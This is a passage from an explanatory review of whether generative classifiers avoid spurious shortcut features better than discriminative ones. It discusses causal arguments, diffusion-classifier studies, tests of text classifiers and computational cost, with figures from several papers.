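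Li and colleagues place CelebA and CivilComments in this middle range, and Waterbirds and FMoW in the range where generative training does better on both. They based these placements on the results, because nobody can measure B or the strength of the noise from a photograph. So the analysis plausibly explains the benchmark results but can't yet predict which method will do better on a new benchmark.

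### Whether the advantage is causal

P(input given label) is a mechanism only if the label causes the input. This is plausible for Waterbirds, because the kind of bird determines what the camera records. In CivilComments, people read a comment and then judge whether it is toxic, so the text causes the label and the mechanism is P(label given text). The discriminative model learns that mechanism directly, but the generative model has higher worst-group accuracy, so the causal direction can't explain its advantage on this benchmark.

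When the label causes the input, the generative approach has a causal argument in its favor. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, propose searching for possible causes and checking each one with a model of how causes produce effects. A generative classifier does something similar when it tries every label. But its labels are usually much coarser than the real causes. Kilbertus and colleagues note that the label "7" covers many intentions, including writing a 7 with a dash through it. If dashed sevens are rare in one country and common in another, P(image given 7) differs between the two countries, even though hands turn intentions into ink in the same way in both.

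P(input given label) can also combine several mechanisms. For Waterbirds, it includes both what each kind of bird looks like and where people photograph it. Only the appearance should stay the same in a new place, but the training objective doesn't separate the two. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) describes a model that explicitly divides the hidden variables into two sets. One set determines the label, the other represents other variation, and both produce the image.

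A workshop abstract of *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* contrasted "causal and spurious" features, but the later version uses "core and spurious". The change is justified because the experiments show at most a preference for features that agree consistently with the label. The more consistent feature is the core one in the artificial problem when σ is small, but the spurious one in the coloured digits.

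### Later tests and costs

More recent results are mixed. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar et al., 2026) compared a classifier based on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, which matches images to captions. Both use the same text encoder. In images of two fruits with different colours, the diffusion classifier assigned the fruit being tested the other fruit's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. But changing the backgrounds of photographs reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy far more than OpenCLIP's, and large objects misled the diffusion classifier more easily.

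Both weaknesses may arise because a diffusion classifier averages its error over the whole image, including the background, which often takes up most of it. Suppose a bird fills 10% of an image. The wrong label raises the error by 0.05 per pixel on the bird, while the right label raises it by 0.01 per pixel on an unusual background. Averaged over the image, the increases are 0.005 for the wrong label and 0.009 for the right one, so the classifier chooses the wrong label.

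Fathi and colleagues show that generative classifiers can depend heavily on a spurious feature in practice as well as in theory. They used pretrained models and didn't train competing classifiers on the same labelled data, so their result isn't a failed replication of Li and colleagues.

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained text classifiers from scratch on nine data sets. With 12 layers, label-first models did better than discriminative encoders when there were few examples, but their advantage shrank as the data grew, which resembles Ng and Jordan's result. With a single layer, only the encoder kept improving, so this pattern doesn't hold for every size of network.

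Kasa and colleagues also deleted random words or word pieces from the texts. The score of the 12-layer label-first model dropped by a tenth when 38% were deleted, while the encoder's score dropped that much only at 51%. Kasa and colleagues contrast this with the robustness that Li and colleagues reported, but they didn't test a change in a spurious correlation, which is a different problem from random deletions. They cite Stanley and colleagues' small study of synthetic brain scans as further evidence that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts.

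Speed is a serious obstacle to using these classifiers. For a task with two labels, Li and colleagues tried 100 samples of noise with each label, so classifying one image took 200 passes through a large network, whereas an ordinary classifier needs one. They say classification currently takes an impractical amount of computation, although training took only two to three days on a single graphics processor. Label-first language models need much less computation to classify because they make just one pass per label.

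Researchers are trying to reduce the computation needed to classify images. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) replaces diffusion with a model that generates images in stages of increasing resolution, so unlikely labels can be discarded early. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) fine-tunes a diffusion model and adds a new training method to improve speed, accuracy and robustness. In medicine, slower classification may be acceptable if it brings other benefits. Favero, Saremi and colleagues report in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* that diffusion classifiers can provide explanations and uncertainty estimates for their predictions.

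Another way to avoid the extra computation at test time is to use the generator only during training. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method that creates additional training images for an ordinary classifier, without labels that identify the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy reached 89.5%, 85.7% and 79.1% on three data sets, higher than earlier methods that used neither such labels nor a specially balanced validation set. The final classifier is discriminative and needs only one pass per image, so the improvement came from changing the training data rather than from applying Bayes' rule to each new image.
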